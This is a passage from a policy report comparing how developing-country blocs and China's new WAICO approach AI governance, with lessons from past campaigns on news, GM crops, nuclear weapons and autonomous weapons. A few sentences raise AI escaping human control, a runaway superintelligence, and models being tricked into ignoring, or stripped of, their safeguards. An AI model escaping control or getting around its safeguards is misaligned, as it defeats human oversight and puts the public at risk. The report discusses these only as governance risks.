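In an intergovernmental meeting at the UN, governments set the agenda and decide the outcome. A multistakeholder meeting gives companies, scientists and campaigners a larger part. Developing countries have a practical reason to prefer intergovernmental meetings, because most of the large AI companies and well-funded campaign groups come from rich countries. A small state has one of 193 seats in an intergovernmental meeting, but it may struggle to be heard among several thousand participants in a multistakeholder one. The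 disadvantage of intergovernmental meetings is that most people who know how to test a frontier model work outside government.

The G77's other priority was development. It wanted the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and asked for finance, capacity building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". That wording puts the main duty on the West, since China counts itself as a developing country.

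The table sets these requests beside the arrangements that the General Assembly had approved in August 2025.

| G77 request | UN arrangement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A platform inside the UN | Yearly meeting open to every member state | Yes |
| Strong intergovernmental foundation | Two ambassadors chair it, but companies, scientists and campaigners also take part | Partly |
| States' priorities central to the outcome | The co-chairs write a summary, and states do not negotiate it | Partly |
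| Attention to developing countries' needs | Capacity building is one of seven subjects | Yes |
| Adequate finance | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | No |
| Technology transfer | No country has to transfer anything | No |

The G77 got most of what it wanted on the agenda and very little that would cost another government money. The table can't show how much of this was due to the G77, because other countries also wanted the meeting at the UN, and the Assembly had settled the main features five months before the January statement. By then the group was arguing about how to apply terms it had already accepted.

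The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the statement. The group asked for AI that is "reliable, explainable, ethical" and responsible, which could cover some safety work. A short opening statement also leaves much out, and safe and trustworthy AI was already on the Dialogue's agenda. Still, a delegation that wanted the meeting to concentrate on dangerous models could easily have asked for that.

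### BRICS and its statement of 2025

BRICS began as a group of four large emerging economies, Brazil, Russia, India and China, and South Africa joined in 2010. Brazil listed 11 members when it chaired the group in 2025, although Saudi Arabia's status was unclear. The group has no charter and decides by consensus, but it has a development bank in Shanghai that lends for infrastructure.

On 6 July 2025, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI rules and stressed each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws. They also asked for wider access to the technology, protection against excessive data collection, and fair payment for people whose work AI developers use.

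Most of the statement sets out the leaders' position on who should govern AI and who should benefit from it. They wanted governance to reduce risks, but they set no tests or limits for developers, including China's. The statement is not binding, and it is hard to identify a company or government that changed its practice because of it.

BRICS could in theory do more, because its members include China, one of the two countries with frontier developers, and several countries that China wants as customers. But its members disagree about how closely to work with Beijing. By the end of July 2026, seven of the 11 had signed up to China's new AI organisation: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not. India, which chaired BRICS that year, had hosted an AI summit in New Delhi a few months earlier.

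### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU) has 55 members, nearly all of which also belong to the NAM. Its Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and recommends that governments write national AI strategies, adapt their laws, train people, and invest in data and computing. The risks it covers are mainly bias, lost jobs, disinformation and harm to African cultures, and it puts no duties on foreign developers.

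It is hard to tell how many governments act on the AU's strategy. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, which fits the AU's timetable, but Mauritius published one in 2018 and Rwanda adopted a national policy in 2023. A count of African countries with AI strategies would therefore overstate the AU's influence, because it would include work that members did independently, in some cases before the AU's strategy existed.

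The AU has been slow to bring binding texts into force. It adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. The convention needed only 15 ratifications to take effect, but it did not receive the fifteenth until May 2023. An AI treaty that took as long would come into force too late, after several generations of models had been released.

Money is another limit. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments and their partners announced an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. That is twenty times the size of the global fund that Guterres asked for in New Delhi, but it is only a target, and the AU relies on outside donors for much of its own budget.

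The AU's advantage is diplomatic. African governments already act together at the UN, as they did over the Pact for the Future, and the AU has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023. It could press in both forums for a specific measure, such as early warning of AI accidents.

### ASEAN's voluntary guide

All 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are also in the NAM. ASEAN's digital ministers issued a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added a supplement on generative AI a year later. The guide sets out seven principles for organisations that design or use AI commercially, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability.

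ASEAN's guide is more practical than most texts of its kind. For example, it tells companies to base the level of human supervision on how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A shop can let software recommend shoes on its own, but a hospital should keep a doctor in charge of diagnosis. Much of this follows a framework Singapore published in 2019.

Companies may ignore the ASEAN guide, and members do not have to report whether anyone uses it. Governments have since taken different approaches. Malaysia issued its own voluntary guidelines in September 2024. Vietnam went much further in December 2025, passing an AI law that sorts systems by risk and puts legal duties on the people who build and use them. The law looks more like the EU's approach than ASEAN's, so it is weak evidence that the guide influenced Vietnam, though the guide clearly did not prevent Vietnam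 from adopting stricter rules.

ASEAN has also started to work on AI safety as a separate subject, and in 2025 its members agreed to set up a safety network that Malaysia had promoted. The network could share test results among governments that cannot afford their own testing institutes. But no ASEAN member has a frontier developer, so they would depend on companies elsewhere for early access to new models.

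### How China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike the other groupings, China's organisation, WAICO, is devoted to AI and based on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters are in Shanghai.

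The AI cooperation organization is not part of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026), although António Guterres attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Botswana Daily News, 2026) presents it as the first body of its kind. That is true only if one leaves out the Global Partnership on AI, which governments founded in 2020 without a treaty.

The clearest outline of the agreement is in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy:

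- A Council of members makes the decisions. It can create working groups and admit other states and organisations as observers.
- A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.
- Any state may join.
- Members respect national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations.

SESEC also lists three priorities for WAICO's work. The most important is capacity building, through training, joint research and wider access to AI services. The other two are matching countries that need AI with suppliers and helping the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds the technical task of aligning members' standards so that their systems work together.

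The Council's voting rule matters because a majority could outvote China, whereas a consensus rule would give every member, including China, a veto. SESEC's outline includes neither a voting rule nor a formula for members' contributions. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the researcher Veronika Blablová wrote in August that little was known about how the organisation would work or who would fund it.

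China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported the foreign ministry as saying that China was the first member to ratify and would now push to get the organisation running. So nearly four months after the ceremony, no other signatory had ratified the agreement, and WAICO had yet to change any rule or practice.

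### Which NAM members joined

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37, and by November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. SESEC's list of the 37 shows how far they overlap with the NAM:

| Region | NAM members that signed | Others that signed |
|---|---|---|
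| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | None |
| Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Iran, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Brazil |
| Europe | Belarus | Georgia, Serbia |

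Twenty-nine of the 37 belong to the NAM, just under a quarter of the movement. They include Uzbekistan, the movement's next chair, but not Uganda, the current chair. Bangladesh, Egypt, India, Nigeria, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia are among the large NAM members missing from the list. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members signed. Two of the four that did not, the Philippines and Thailand, are treaty allies of the United States.

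SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on national figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40 per cent, and more than two-fifths of their people live in China. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls all 29 of the original signatories countries of the Global South, though they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which the term does not usually cover. It also reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

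Any of the governments that stayed out could still join the organisation. Some may be waiting to see the voting and funding rules. India has the most obvious reasons for caution, because it has a border dispute with China, has joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition, and hopes to supply AI to developing countries itself.

### The case for joining

In support of WAICO, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues, as the UN's own reports do, that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits WAICO with giving the Global South more of a voice. A new organisation can improve representation, though it doesn't reduce fragmentation. WAICO has 13 African members, one more than the number of African countries that endorsed the New Delhi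 declaration. They joined before WAICO had written any standards, whereas the governments in the G7's Friends Group joined after the G7 had finished its code.

Access to AI is probably the stronger attraction. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CEIAS reports that he also promised cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. The training offer is modest, since dividing the places evenly among the G77's 134 members would give each country seven or eight a year.

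Chinese models matter more than the courses. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and adapt. According to Chatham House, it ranked in the top three on one index of model performance, behind two Claude models, and costs much less to run than the leading American ones. The US government's order to Anthropic in June probably made such models more attractive. Blablová writes that China may look more predictable than the United States after sudden changes in American policy.

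The supply of open models may not last, though. Chatham House cites Financial Times reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. In a comment for CEIAS, Alicia García Herrero, who elsewhere proposed a non-aligned AI coalition, argues that Chinese developers may run short of the money they need to keep up, because a company that gives its model away cannot charge much for it. Countries that had downloaded a model could keep it, but they would have no claim to the next one.

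### The case that joining means aligning with Beijing

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues in the same CEIAS collection that China is building parallel institutions to make its approach to AI look normal. That approach rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the internet and digital technology on its territory, which in practice can mean censorship without regard to human rights law. WAICO could succeed without replacing the UN or the OECD, because officials who had trained together and worked on the same standards could then argue for China's positions in those more influential forums.

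Blablová expects the influence to come more through products than through documents. In her account, WAICO mostly packages work that China already does with individual countries, and it gives China a standing group of supporters at the UN and more openings for its AI. A hospital system built on Chinese models and cloud services would bring Chinese technical choices with it, even if the health ministry had never consulted a WAICO standard. SESEC compares this with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will take a variety of approaches or adopt Chinese standards.

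WAICO's membership list is some evidence against the bluntest version of this criticism. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the OECD's partnership on AI. Kenya was a founding member of the network of government testing institutes that Britain and the United States helped to start, and Indonesia is negotiating to join the OECD. These governments seem to be joining several groups rather than choosing a side. The members also do not vote as a bloc at the UN. Russia and the Republic of the Congo both signed the WAICO agreement, but in 2024 Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future and the Republic of the Congo led the motion that stopped it.

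That evidence is a weak guide to later years, when leaving could be harder. China provides the headquarters, has made the only large pledges so far, and is the only member with frontier developers. Even with one vote each, members that depend on China for training and software would hesitate to vote for a rule that Chinese companies disliked. The sensible test is whether the Council ever adopts something China did not propose, which it has not yet had the chance to do.

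### What WAICO offers on safety

The founding texts mention safety in general terms. The foreign ministry describes the aim as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC's outline refers to mitigating risks. Xi went further in his launch speech, calling for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems, according to Chatham House. It also says China's vision is for AI to stay under human control instead of training itself into a superintelligence that people cannot control.

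This is closer to the concern about catastrophe than anything in the G77's statement. Chatham House adds that in China "human control" effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A government could share the worry about runaway AI and still not want the Party to hold that control. WAICO's members have not agreed on dangerous capabilities to test for, or on any duty to report accidents to each other.

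WAICO's main offer, support for open-source AI, may also undermine safety, because it could spread capable models faster than the means to control them. Blablová notes that, in several studies, some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards altogether. If Beijing restricted downloads, it would reduce this danger but also remove much of what attracted the members.

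Blablová suggests a better outcome, in which WAICO encourages stricter testing of Chinese models. WAICO has an advantage in doing this because China has legal power over its developers and wants the other members' business. Indonesia or Brazil could ask for independent test results before their public services adopted a model, and the Council could set up a working group to agree on the tests. The members would have to want stricter testing enough to ask their host for it.

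### The groupings compared

The table uses the G77's 134 members as a proxy for the developing countries and includes the NAM for comparison. The last two columns are judgements.

| Grouping | Share of developing countries | Independence from the United States and China | Attention to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | Almost 90% | Fairly high; China is only an observer | Human control of nuclear weapons; nothing specific on frontier models |
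| G77 and China | 100% | Low towards China, which negotiates alongside it | None in its January 2026 statement |
| BRICS | 7% | Low towards China, a member with a veto | General promise to reduce risks |
| African Union | 40% | Fairly high, but dependent on donors | Little; mostly bias, jobs and disinformation |
| ASEAN | 8% | Fairly high as a group, though members lean different ways | Guidance on human oversight; a planned safety network |
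| WAICO | 22% | Low towards China, its founder and host | Human control as a stated aim; no tests or limits |

The groupings with the most resources are less independent than some others. China can offer models, training and a headquarters, but it will have a say in how members use them. The African Union and ASEAN are freer to criticise both powers, but they have much less to offer a country that needs computing power. The G77 has enough members to shape a UN agenda, but it would struggle to make demands of Chinese developers while China negotiates alongside it.

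ASEAN and the African Union also have permanent staff who can follow a subject between summits, which the NAM lacks. If either wanted to take up frontier AI, it could start with a narrow request, such as asking developers to share safety test results in the region's main languages. However, the NAM's demand for human control over nuclear weapons is still probably the most specific position any of the six has taken on catastrophic risk, and it concerns military systems rather than the commercial models that most worry safety researchers.

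## Whether countries without frontier AI can change its rules

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) and the other groupings of developing countries have not yet agreed on a specific demand about frontier AI. If they agreed on one, such as having independent experts test every new model, they would still have to get the United States and China to accept it. Developing countries have faced this problem before, with news agencies, genetically modified crops, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. They usually had enough votes and often won a text they could accept, but the states with the technology changed their conduct mainly when they needed something that the weaker states controlled.

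### The campaign for a new information order

In the early 1970s four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the foreign news in the world's newspapers. NAM governments complained that Africans read reports about neighbouring countries by journalists from London, Paris or New York, and that these journalists wrote mainly about coups and famines. They wanted a New World Information and Communication Order, with a more balanced flow of news, money for their own media and, in some versions, a right to correct false reports.

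They organised inside the movement first. Leaders took up the subject at their Algiers summit in 1973, and in 1975 several members' news agencies began to exchange stories through a pool run by Tanjug, the Yugoslav agency. The members then took the campaign to UNESCO, where every state has one vote. UNESCO adopted a declaration on the mass media in 1978 and endorsed the new order in a resolution in 1980. It also set up a programme, which still exists, to fund media projects in poorer countries.

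The United States, which paid a quarter of UNESCO's budget, left at the end of 1984. The Reagan administration complained of politicised debates, hostility to a free press and uncontrolled spending. Britain left a year later, as did Singapore, a NAM member. In 1989 UNESCO went back to stressing the free flow of information. Britain rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003, although the United States is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Newspapers kept buying Western agency copy and rarely used the pool's material, much of which came from government news services.

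The campaign had no leverage over the agencies, whose customers were mostly in rich countries. Its demands were also easy to discredit. Several of the governments that supported it most strongly censored their own press, so Western editors could present the whole programme as an attack on free speech. A campaign for AI rules that stresses national sovereignty could meet the same response, particularly if some of its supporters also want to control what chatbots tell their citizens.

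### The treaty on genetically modified organisms

Developing countries did better with the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. In the 1990s a few countries grew nearly all the world's genetically modified crops, and many importers had no laws or laboratories to assess them. Importing governments wanted the right to refuse a shipment before it arrived, even if scientists had not yet proved it harmful.

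Almost all of the G77 negotiated together as the Like-Minded Group, with the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher as its main spokesman. Six exporters, known as the Miami Group, opposed them: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. Three of the six were developing countries, and Chile was in the NAM. The exporters blocked a deal at Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but governments adopted the treaty in Montreal 11 months later. The European Union also wanted strict rules, so the developing countries had a rich ally with a large market.

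The Protocol is binding, and its main rule works in three steps:

1. Before the first shipment of a modified seed or other living organism that people will release into the environment, the exporter notifies the importing country.
2. The importing government assesses the risk and has 270 days to decide.
3. It may refuse or restrict the import even if the science is uncertain.

The exporters won a much lighter procedure for bulk grain, which made up most of the trade. Shippers only had to state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The negotiators also postponed deciding who pays for damage, and a supplement covering this took effect only in 2018.

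The Protocol now has more than 170 parties, but only Uruguay has joined among the six exporters. The United States could not join because it never ratified the parent treaty on biodiversity. The area planted with genetically modified crops still grew, from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to more than 200 million in 2023.

The exporters did become more careful about what they shipped. In 2013 China began to reject American maize that contained a variety it had not approved, and the seed company Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from American farmers and traders. Seed companies now generally seek approval in the main importing countries before they sell a new variety. China's own law and the size of its market were the main causes of this change, but the Protocol gives smaller countries a legal basis for the same kind of refusal and a procedure to copy.

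A similar rule for AI would require developers to notify a government and get its consent before offering a new model in its country. That could protect people from a badly tested product. It would do little about a model that escapes control in a Californian data centre before anyone exports it, and customs officers could not block a model that anyone can download.

### The 1995 vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

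In 1995 the nuclear powers needed the NAM's votes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a majority of its parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted an indefinite extension. Many NAM governments preferred fixed periods, because they could then make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

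The movement never agreed on this as a common position. Its members met in Bandung in late April, while the conference was under way in New York, and failed to settle their differences. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, supported indefinite extension in return for a set of principles and stronger reviews. The United States lobbied governments one by one. Venezuela's ambassador, who had argued for fixed periods, resigned when his government changed sides. Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, already a majority of the 178 parties, while Indonesia's rival proposal had about a dozen.

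The conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a package of promises: a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996, negotiations on ending production of material for bombs, "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce their arsenals, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. Both stopped in 1996, when governments completed the test ban treaty, so the promises had some effect. But the treaty is still not in force, negotiations on bomb material have never got going, and there is no Middle East zone. American and Russian arsenals shrank a great deal, mainly through agreements between the two countries.

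Members still refer to the bargain. In October 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement told the General Assembly's First Committee that the indefinite extension was "inextricably linked" to the Middle East resolution, and criticised the "persistent lack of implementation". According to *NAM warns world slipping into deeper danger of nuclear weapons* (Kiva, 2026), Uganda's ambassador, Adonia Ayebare, was still urging the nuclear powers to disarm at the treaty's 2026 review conference. Members had already agreed to the indefinite extension, so they could no longer withhold it to press for disarmament.

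A more united movement might have got firmer promises, but it could not easily have threatened to let the treaty end. Most members feared that their neighbours would build nuclear weapons, and the treaty protected them from that. They would have the same difficulty with a treaty against dangerous AI, since refusing to sign would leave them more exposed. But they could ask from the start for the treaty to run for fixed periods, so that the leading powers would need their agreement to renew it every few years.

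### The NAM's position on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. About a third of UN members have not joined the convention.

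In November 2024, the Geneva chapter of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) objected to what it saw as an excessive focus on light arms and told the parties to the convention that they should give the highest priority to controlling the most sophisticated and destructive conventional weapons. The NAM made its clearest demand in paragraph 65 of the October 2025 statement, where its members that belong to the convention reported that they "have agreed that there is an urgent need to pursue a legally-binding instrument".

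The movement as a whole committed itself to less. It said that autonomous weapons raise legal and ethical questions that governments should discuss thoroughly, and it urged faster progress on the draft then under discussion. The members set no deadline and named no type of weapon they wanted to ban. In the same statement, they affirmed the sovereign right of states to make, import and export conventional arms, so a member developing its own armed drones could accept the whole text.

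India is such a member. It belongs to both the NAM and the convention, but Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), an Austrian newspaper report, listed India, the United States, Russia and Israel as the four states opposing binding rules just before the decisive conference. Paragraph 65, like the NAM's other texts, did not commit India to anything.

### The votes in New York

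Since 2023 Austria has led a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, where a majority is enough to pass it. NAM members have cast most of the votes in favour and some of the votes against. According to the United Nations, four of the five states that voted no in 2023 were NAM members (Belarus, India, Mali and Niger), as were five of the eight that abstained. When the full Assembly voted in 2024, NAM members Belarus and North Korea voted against the text with Russia. The 15 states that abstained included NAM members Fiji, India, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

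On 6 November 2025 the Committee approved the third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first two, voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The majority was large partly because the resolution asked for little. The Assembly called on the convention's parties to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It did not start negotiations or arrange more informal talks in New York like those that 96 states had attended in May. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called this "extremely disappointing" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Fifteen of the 31 sponsors were NAM members, but an Austrian initiative had brought the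 sponsors together.

### What consensus did in Geneva

Support for a treaty also grew inside the convention. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). If the convention had decided by majority, those 66, just over half, could have started treaty negotiations on their own.

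The NAM has helped keep the consensus rule in place. Its members value consensus in security talks because it protects them from rules they have not accepted. In October 2025 they endorsed it for the UN's work on cyber security and for the Conference on Disarmament. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, however, Sri Lanka asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a treaty and argued that consensus "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress".

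The movement also gave up a chance to lead the decisive conference. The presidency rotates among regional groups, and Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the Eastern European group passed up its turn in November 2025, leaving the NAM to nominate someone. The NAM had no candidate. The Western group then nominated Switzerland's ambassador in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the September meeting. A president cannot overrule an objection, but manages the drafting and decides which compromises to try first.

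The group of government experts finished its work early on 5 September. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the preparatory meeting said the experts had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). So the experts left the question of whether the rules would bind anyone to the review conference in November.

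Governments drew different conclusions from the experts' text. New Zealand wanted to move to negotiating binding rules. France asked for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", which could mean much less than that. The United States wanted a new mandate that built on the text, and called the convention the best forum because all the key countries belong to it. Russia argued that problems with conventional weapons should be addressed through full compliance with existing law, and offered only to continue discussing separate questions.

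The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over what observers could do, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had warned in September that campaign groups should not make "politicised" accusations against governments. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Panama was the only NAM member among the seven, although Brazil and Mexico are NAM observers.

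The proposal failed. On 21 November, a day late, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They started work on international rules but left open whether these would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so the two-year schedule was a small gain for the majority.

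Accounts of the conference differ on which states prevented a stronger outcome. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* added Israel. One objection was enough to block a decision, so a government that disliked binding rules could let another take the blame. That makes it hard to know how many states the majority would have to win over next time.

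Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Campaigners told the agency that armies in a few conflicts had already used drones that can strike on their own. New Zealand had warned in September that states were developing and using such weapons faster. After 13 years of talks, the majority had a definition, a set of elements and a new deadline, but there was little sign that any military power had held back a weapon because of them.

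The 66 parties could still leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, although the United States largely avoided using landmines for many years, perhaps partly because of the stigma. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore restrain its members in peacetime and might put some pressure on other countries, but it would not bind those that build most of the weapons.

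### Votes and legitimacy

Weaker states have more to bargain with over frontier AI than over autonomous weapons, because AI companies want users, workers, electricity and minerals from around the world. Armies buy their weapons from their own or allied suppliers and do not need customers in countries such as Ghana.

Votes are the easiest thing for these countries to withhold. The NAM's 120 members could use their votes to open negotiations in the General Assembly, or to deny the United States and China the broad approval they like to have for their own resolutions. Neither would slow AI developers, who do not need a UN resolution to train a model. Withholding votes usually carries little risk, although a government that depends on American aid or Chinese loans may come under the kind of pressure that Venezuela faced in 1995.

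These votes would matter more if the two powers agreed to limit dangerous training runs and also needed countries that could host those runs to join. Those countries could ask for warnings of accidents, access to ordinary AI services and a treaty that lapses unless they renew it.

Legitimacy is harder to measure. A government can less easily dismiss a rule as foreign interference or as protection for a few companies if most of the world supports it. Withholding approval is easy, but the pressure works slowly and only on leaders who care how others see them. On autonomous weapons, the UN Secretary-General, the pope, the Red Cross and 156 governments asked for action, but the main military powers still refused to commit themselves.

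### Minerals

Two African governments raised minerals when they spoke about AI in September 2026. The prime minister of DR Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the UN General Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, and connected this to processing more of its minerals at home. In the extracts that Jahangir and Hendrix chose to report, neither speaker threatened to withhold anything.

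DR Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can restrict supply. In February 2025 it suspended exports because prices were low, and in October it replaced the ban with yearly quotas. The price more than doubled within the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries for vehicles and electronics. Chips contain very little, and data centres can use backup batteries that contain none. Chinese companies own many of the largest Congolese mines and refine most of the metal, so a new ban would hurt Chinese battery makers long before it delayed an American AI developer.

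South Africa mines about 70 per cent of the world's platinum and most of its ruthenium, which are both used in hard disks. An export ban would probably raise the price of data storage, but it would be unlikely to stop a training run, because each disk needs only a tiny amount and manufacturers can draw on stocks and recycled metal.

Countries gain more bargaining power from processing minerals than from mining them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. After China tightened export controls in 2025, the United States suspended some of its own trade measures as part of a truce. No African producer has a comparable position in refining, so Lamola's point about processing matters for bargaining as well as for jobs.

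Indonesia, a NAM member, shows how a producer of raw materials can move into processing them. It banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and mostly Chinese investors built smelters there to keep their supply. Indonesia got the smelters because investors wanted the nickel and could profit from processing it there. It would be much harder to make nickel sales conditional on independent testing of AI models, since the companies that buy nickel don't train the models.

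A mineral embargo would mainly hurt the country that tried it. Copper and cobalt bring in most of DR Congo's export income. Its government also signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025, when it wanted American help against rebels in the east. Cutting off American buyers over AI policy would put that help at risk. A quota shared by several producers would be safer for each of them, but every member would profit by selling more than its share.

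### Data centre sites and skilled workers

Countries have some power over developers that rent data centres on their territory. Closing a large site could delay a training run by weeks or months while the developer found chips and electricity elsewhere. The delay would probably be short for American companies, which have most of their computing power at home. Chinese companies depend more on rented foreign data centres because of American chip controls, so a refusal by South-East Asian hosts would hurt them more. A boycott meant to restrain both powers equally would therefore mainly help the United States.

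A host country that closed a data centre to force a change in a developer's safety policy would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue, and could also lose its supply of chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, needs American export licences for the advanced chips in the large data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. If the Emirati government closed the site, the US government could stop licensing replacement chips. A host could more realistically require operators to report very large training runs and admit inspectors. It would have the most influence before construction starts, when the developer has several sites to compare but has not yet obtained the land and power it needs.

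Skilled workers are even harder for a state to withhold. Indian engineers work throughout the American AI industry, and losing many of them at once would slow a developer. But most already live in the United States, and an Indian ban on emigration would violate the right to leave one's country and reduce the money that Indians abroad send home. If governments in Kenya or the Philippines stopped local firms from rating AI answers, developers could use firms elsewhere, and the local workers would lose their income.

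These governments can regulate data work. A minimum wage for data workers, for example, would cost developers little compared with what they spend on computing power. It would improve the workers' lives without affecting the speed of frontier research.

### Markets

Of the assets these countries hold, access to customers has most clearly changed what AI companies do. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. The service returned after OpenAI gave users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training, and added an age check for Italian users. Italy is in the G7 and acted under EU law, but two NAM members saw a similar result. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. The company restricted the feature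 within days, but the blocks were not the only cause, because British and European regulators were pressing it at the same time. Both governments later restored access.

Each of these disputes was about a feature the company could change at little expense. A developer would resist much harder if a government asked it to stop training its next model, because falling behind a rival could cost it more than losing the Indonesian market. Customers in poorer countries also pay less, so their governments can threaten less of a company's revenue.

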